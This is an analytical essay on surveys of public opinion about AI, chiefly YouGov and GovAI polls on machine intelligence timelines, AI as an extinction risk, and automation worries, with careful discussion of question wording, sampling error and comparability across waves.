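Zhang and Dafoe dealt with this problem by telling their 2,000 American respondents what they meant. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their Center for the Governance of AI report, defines the term as the ability of machines to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human can do each of them today. The tasks include answering subtle common-sense questions like those travel agents face, but not work that law or custom restricts to humans, such as jury service.

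The median respondent gave a 54% chance of such machines by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Opinions varied widely, and a quarter of respondents put the chance by 2028 at 30% or less. Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using a method from a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The public's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

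Different definitions could explain some of this 35-year gap, since Grace and colleagues required machines to outperform all humans at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains much. In a July 2017 pilot, they asked a different American sample about AI with the intelligence of an average human, and the median forecast was still a 44% chance by 2027. The researchers' date was also a forecast, so the gap does not prove that the public was naive.

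More seriously, the 54% may not have been a forecast at all. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents estimated how likely each of fifteen global disasters was to happen within ten years and do significant harm to at least a tenth of humanity. Taken literally, their average answers implied that about eight would. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have been drawn to the middle answer, 40–60%, and warn against reading the percentages literally. The 54% median is in the same range, and many respondents may have meant little more than "perhaps" by their answers.

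For the question about consequences, respondents supposed that high-level machine intelligence could exist one day and chose its likely overall effect on humanity. They did not have to estimate a probability. In total, 26% expected a good outcome, including 5% who expected an extremely good one. Another 22% thought it would be bad on balance, 12% thought it would be "extremely bad" and possibly lead to human extinction, and 18% didn't know.

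The 12% is well below the 27% who told YouGov in 2014 that AI would probably end humanity, but this is weak evidence that fear had fallen, because the 2014 question offered only one pessimistic answer and the 2018 question included milder bad outcomes. Those who made up the 12% did not necessarily expect extinction, since their answer covered anything extremely bad. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 9% that AI researchers gave for the same outcome in the 2016 survey, which was the average probability they assigned to it. If 12% of people choose the worst answer, the average probability that the whole population assigns to it could be well above or below 12%.

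Building machines that could do nearly everyone's job was supported by 31% and opposed by 27%, while developing AI in general was supported by 41% and opposed by 22%. Some people who welcomed translation software and disease diagnosis evidently did not support the more capable machines.

### What random wording can and cannot settle

YouGov's polls sometimes ask about "robots" and sometimes about "AI", and Zhang and Dafoe tested whether the wording affects people's answers. They showed each respondent one of three statements, chosen at random, saying that AI, robots, or both "require careful management". On average 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the differences between the three versions were not statistically significant.

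With about 670 people per version, such a test would usually miss a difference of less than 4 points, or somewhat more after weighting. The statement is also so mild that almost nobody objects to it, so the wording could make little difference. The result suggests that people answer similarly about robots and AI when the subject is regulation. It does not show that they would do so if the question were about extinction, where a walking machine and a piece of software suggest very different dangers.

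Random assignment largely removes any lean in YouGov's panel from comparisons between the three groups, but not from the 82% figure. Zhang and Dafoe registered their planned analysis in advance, which guards against picking out striking results afterwards but does not correct any lean in the panel. They describe their findings as "more suggestive than conclusive".

Another of their experiments suggested that some people miss items on a list through inattention, which rewording the question cannot fix. It randomly gave people the term AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, without defining it, and asked which of ten technologies used it. Most of those given "AI" ticked virtual assistants (63%) and driverless cars (56%), but most did not tick Google Search or Google Translate. Ignorance might explain those omissions, but it hardly explains why only 68% of those given "robotics" ticked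 industrial robots. Zhang and Dafoe found that people who had spent too little or too much time on the survey were more likely to leave boxes empty. YouGov also asked Britons to choose which items on a list were robots, so some of the 39% who did not count driverless cars and robot vacuum cleaners may not have been paying attention.

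## Questions asked more than once, before and after ChatGPT

The best British evidence on how fear of AI has changed comes from a question about human extinction in general. YouGov showed people a list of threats, from nuclear war to the bees dying out, and let them pick up to three as the most likely causes. It then asked whether the government should be making contingency plans for each threat.

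The table gives results for four waves of the survey. The sample sizes come from Field for 2016, YouGov (2022) for January 2022, and Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency plans* for 2023. A dash means YouGov's article gives no figure.

| Wave | GB adults | Picked robots / AI | Picked nuclear war | Picked climate change | Want plans for robots / AI |
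|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–12 September 2016 | 1,581 | 5% | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| 21–23 January 2022 | 1,747 | 7% | 43% | 42% | 43% |
| February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine | — | 7% | 61% | 41% | about 44% |
| 31 May–1 June 2023 | 2,076 | 17% | 55% | 38% | 64% |

YouGov asked which causes would be most likely if humanity did die out, so respondents could pick AI without expecting it to kill everyone. In January 2022, only 9% of Britons thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime. That share had barely changed by 2023, according to YouGov (2023), while the share picking AI had more than doubled, moving it up the ranking of possible causes.

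### From 5% to 7% to 17%

The rise from 5% to 7% is small enough that chance could explain it. For a difference between two samples, the margin of error combines the uncertainty of both:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{1581}+\frac{0.07\times0.93}{1747}}=1.96\times0.0082=0.016$$

That is 1.6 points, so a rise of exactly 2 points would just count as statistically significant. But YouGov rounds its percentages, so the rise from 5% to 7% could be anywhere between about 1 and 3 points. Weighting also widens the margin, and a 2-point rise is no longer significant if the margin grows by more than a quarter. In YouGov's American tables of August 2025, weighting widened it by about a third.

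A question that came just before the list may also have helped AI in January 2022. YouGov first asked whether extinction was more likely to result from technology or from an environmental cause, and it gave artificial intelligence as an example of technology. Anyone who had never considered AI as a threat had therefore just seen it described as one. YouGov's article on the 2016 results mentions no such question. (The list itself changed too, since it left out zombies in January 2022, but almost nobody had picked them.)

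The rise from 7% to 17%, by contrast, exceeds the margin of error, which by the same calculation is 2.0 points, or about 2.7 if British weights are as uneven as the American ones. Allowing for rounding, the rise is at least 9 points, more than three times the larger margin.

Its cause is less clear. The last two waves were 15 months apart, with nine of those months before ChatGPT's release and six after. The last wave also began the day after the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Like the American poll after Hawking's interview, this wave took place while a warning was in the news, and some of the 17% may have forgotten the warning by the autumn.

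When YouGov gave Americans the same list in August 2025, 16% of 1,128 people picked AI. In late September, 12% of 1,101 people did, according to YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025). That 4-point fall is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce, after allowing for weighting. In September the list followed ten questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world, which may have contributed to the fall. AI's share moved twice as far in about six weeks as it did in Britain between 2016 and 2022, which is a good reason not to draw conclusions from the 2-point British change.

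### Three choices each

Because respondents can pick no more than three threats, someone can stop picking AI while fearing it as much as before. Suppose a woman would pick climate change, a pandemic and AI. Then Russia invades Ukraine and she starts to worry about nuclear war. To pick nuclear war, she has to drop one of the other three, perhaps AI.

The share choosing nuclear war rose from 43% to 61% after the invasion. If every extra vote had displaced a vote for another threat, in proportion to each threat's popularity, climate change would have lost nearly 5 points. It lost one, and YouGov described all the other causes as "effectively unchanged", so most of the new votes for nuclear war must have come from choices that respondents had previously left unused. In January, the shares for all threats added up to 203% and 14% of respondents answered "don't know", so those who picked any threat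 picked 2.4 on average. AI stayed at 7%, but this doesn't show whether it lost votes, because a proportional loss would have been less than one point.

Differences between voters suggest that the limit on choices does matter for AI, because people who don't believe in a climate catastrophe have a choice left for something else. In January 2022, 10% of Conservative voters picked AI and 30% picked climate change, compared with 6% and 61% of Labour voters. The American survey of August 2025 has the same pattern, with 18% of Republicans picking AI and 12% picking climate change, compared with 12% and 56% of Democrats. Before weighting, each gap over AI is only just larger than chance would allow, but both are in the same direction.

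Elsey and Moss (2024) suggest this explanation for a similar result in *British public perception of existential risks*. In their survey for Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI and were much less likely than others to name climate change.

Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they also asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without a list to choose from, the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. After weighting, 9% named AI, 58% climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% a pandemic.

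The 9% doesn't mean that fear had nearly halved since YouGov's 17%, because the surveys were run differently. Elsey and Moss recruited people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and set a time limit of a century, which YouGov did not. More importantly, about nine in ten of their respondents named exactly three causes, compared with roughly two each in YouGov's 2023 poll, which should have pushed every share up. The share for climate change was indeed 20 points higher than in YouGov's poll, but the share for AI was lower, so a list probably does bring out answers that people would not give unprompted.

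Elsey and Moss offer two reasons why people might pick extinction by AI from a list but not write it in themselves. It may not occur to them until they see it listed, and then seem plausible. Or they may have thought of it but feel silly writing it down. Both effects would inflate YouGov's percentage for AI in every wave, so the list can still be used to measure change. The first effect may well have grown, though, because someone who had spent the spring of 2023 reading about AI had more reason to find the option plausible than someone who saw it in 2016.

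### The wish for government plans

In the question about contingency plans, respondents judge each threat separately and can choose as many as they like, so support for planning against AI cannot fall just because another threat has become more frightening. Support for plans to deal with robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released. YouGov called this the biggest single change in the survey. The margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, or 4 after weighting.

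| Threat | Want plans, 2016 | Want plans, January 2022 | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots / AI | 27% | 43% | +16 | 2.0 |
| Pandemic | 73% | 84% | +11 | 1.9 |
| Climate change | 75% | 81% | +6 | 1.4 |
| Nuclear war | 76% | 79% | +3 | 1.2 |

Percentage points somewhat exaggerate AI's rise relative to threats that started near 75%, which had little room to grow. The last column therefore uses odds, the number of people who want plans divided by the number who don't or are unsure. The odds for AI doubled, and those for a pandemic nearly doubled. Support for planning against AI therefore grew about as fast as support for planning against another pandemic, even though Britons lived through one in those years.

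It is unclear why more people wanted a plan for AI. Covid may have made people keener on planning in general, but that would not explain why support rose so much more for AI than for nuclear war. Only 7% saw AI as a leading cause of extinction, so the increase didn't depend on more people holding that view. It takes little conviction to want a plan (in January 2022, 15% wanted one for an alien invasion), and people can want one for robots that cause blackouts or unemployment rather than extinction.

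By June 2023 support had reached 64%, up another 20 points in 15 months. Part of that increase may reflect growing support for planning in general. Between January 2022 and June 2023, support for plans against meteorites rose from 57% to 62%, and against volcanic eruptions and tsunamis from 61% to 64%, without any comparable news. If the general trend accounts for 3 to 5 points of AI's increase, at least 15 remain. A little under half of the 37-point rise since 2016 came before ChatGPT, and a comparison that starts in early 2022 misses that part.

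### Robots cleverer than people

YouGov has also repeated questions on subjects other than extinction. Respondents to its American tracker on robot intelligence can say that most robots have already developed higher intelligence than humans, that robots will be able to in future, or that they never will. They can also answer "none of these" or "don't know". Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) charts the share giving each answer in each wave, with YouGov's rounded percentages rescaled to add up to 100%.

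There are eleven waves up to 31 December 2025. The first four, dated 7 January 2021, 1 July 2021, 6 January 2022 and 30 June 2022, are the baseline. Having four is an advantage over the British extinction question, because they show how much the answers vary between half-years without an event like ChatGPT's release.

Having four baseline waves also reduces the role of chance. For results near 50%, a later wave has to differ from a single baseline wave by 4.4 points for the change to be statistically significant, but from the average of all four by only 3.5 points. Weighting raises both thresholds by roughly a third.

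The harder problem is the word "robots", which in 2021 was a natural word for clever machines of any kind. Since then, the machines that have impressed people most have been chatbots. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is cleverer than she is may still say that robots are not, because she is thinking of robot vacuum cleaners. The question's meaning can therefore change even though YouGov has kept the wording constant, as a tracker must.

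The British version opens with the same words as the American one, and YouGov interviews 1,968 to 2,022 adults each time. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023), on a British news site, reported in October that 50% thought robots would be able to develop higher intelligence in future, 19% thought they would not and 18% did not know.

YouGov's British poll of 2018 is a poor baseline for the British tracker. The share expecting robots to overtake people in future was 38% in 2018 and 50% in 2023, but in 2018 another 21% thought robots were already ahead. In 2023 at most 13% thought so, as that figure also includes "none of these". Belief that machines had already overtaken people is unlikely to have fallen by at least 8 points in ChatGPT's first year. The tracker probably sets a higher bar, as the American version does by referring to "most robots", so that people who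 would have said "already" in 2018 said "in future" in 2023. The two answers together made up 59% in 2018 and at most 63% in 2023, while the share who said "never" was 20% and then 19%.

### Workers and automation

YouGov's other American tracker asks workers how worried they are "that your type of work could be automated within your lifetime". It began on 14 January 2021 and also has four waves from before ChatGPT. Its waves are small, with only 460 to 568 respondents each, according to Our World in Data's *How worried are Americans about being automated out of a job?*. When results are near 50%, two waves of 500 must differ by more than 6 points, or about 8 after weighting, for the change to be statistically significant. The tracker would therefore take a long time to detect a rise of a point or two a year.

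The British counterpart, YouGov's *How much Brits worry about the automation of their work*, uses the same wording and has about twice as many respondents, with between 914 and 1,133 working adults in each poll. The margin of error for a difference between two polls is about 4.4 points before weighting.

Neither tracker continues the American poll of July 2015, because that poll was about losing a job to technology and the trackers are about a type of work. A bus driver close to retirement could expect machines to drive every bus one day without fearing for her own wages. The meaning of "automated" has probably changed too. An office worker might have thought of factory robots in 2021 and of the software that drafts her emails by 2026.

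### Newer questions without a baseline

Most of the figures that appear in the news come from questions YouGov introduced after ChatGPT. The table sets them beside the repeated ones.

| Question | Country | Newest result or wave | Before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI among the likeliest causes of extinction | Britain | 17% (June 2023); a further wave in January 2025 | 5% and 7% |
| Government should plan for AI threats | Britain | 64% (June 2023) | 27% and 43% |
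| Robots and human intelligence | United States | Wave of 31 December 2025 | Four waves |
| Automation of one's type of work | United States | Wave of 7 January 2026 | Four waves |
| Concern that AI will end the human race | United States | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% (September 2026) | None |
| Worry about AI and jobs one's family depends on | United States | 51% very or somewhat worried (May 2026) | None |
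| Concern that AI could threaten humanity | Britain | 75% (December 2025) | None |

The January 2025 wave of the British extinction question had 2,225 respondents, according to Field. Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, written for the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, reports that two thirds picked nuclear war. That is about 12 points more than in 2023, so anyone comparing AI's share in the two waves has to consider whether some respondents picked nuclear war instead of AI.

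The American question with the longest record since ChatGPT is how concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov first asked it in April 2023, when 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. By the end of 2024 the total had fallen to 36% of 1,110 people, according to MarketingProfs, a drop much larger than chance would explain. Because YouGov first asked the question in 2023, the results don't show whether 46% was already far above the 2022 level. Monmouth University's telephone question, first asked in 2015, is a better guide to that.

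In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. This is solid evidence of change since 2023. It also makes the list of extinction causes look like a weaker measure of worry on the left, because Democrats had been less likely than Republicans to pick AI from it a year earlier. Some of that reversal may be a real change during the year, but respondents also can't choose climate change instead when the question is about AI alone.

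A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that "concerned" in the question could refer to how probable the outcome is or to how terrible it would be. Monmouth's question about worry has the same problem. So does the British figure of 75%, which comes from a December 2025 YouGov question about concern that AI could pose a threat to humanity. That is more than double the 36% who saw AI as a threat in the British Science Association's 2016 survey, but being concerned that AI could be a threat takes much less conviction than seeing it as one.

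In September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov avoided this problem by asking Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (YouGov, 2026). The question is clearly about plausibility, though "realistic" could mean a chance of 1% or of 50%. Because the wording is new, the result can only serve as a baseline for later polls.

Results on jobs depend even more on the question asked. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 25% of Americans were very worried and 26% somewhat worried about AI's effect on jobs that they and their families depended on. In August 2025, only 22% of employed Americans had been very or fairly worried about AI's impact on their current job. Worry may have grown in between, but the later question also covers a parent's fears for a son or daughter. The August 2025 question is closer in subject to the July 2015 poll,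 in which 19% were very or somewhat worried about losing a job to technology. The wording differs too much to establish a trend, but these two results show no sign of a large increase in workers' fear for the jobs they have.

Direct questions about machine intelligence have a similar problem: unlike the tracker, they have no answers from 2021. In 2026 YouGov found that 33% of Americans thought AI could already think better than the average person and 29% thought it was worse. In a Yahoo and YouGov poll of October 2025, reported by Android Central, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Both questions are about AI rather than robots, so they fit what people now use better than the tracker does.
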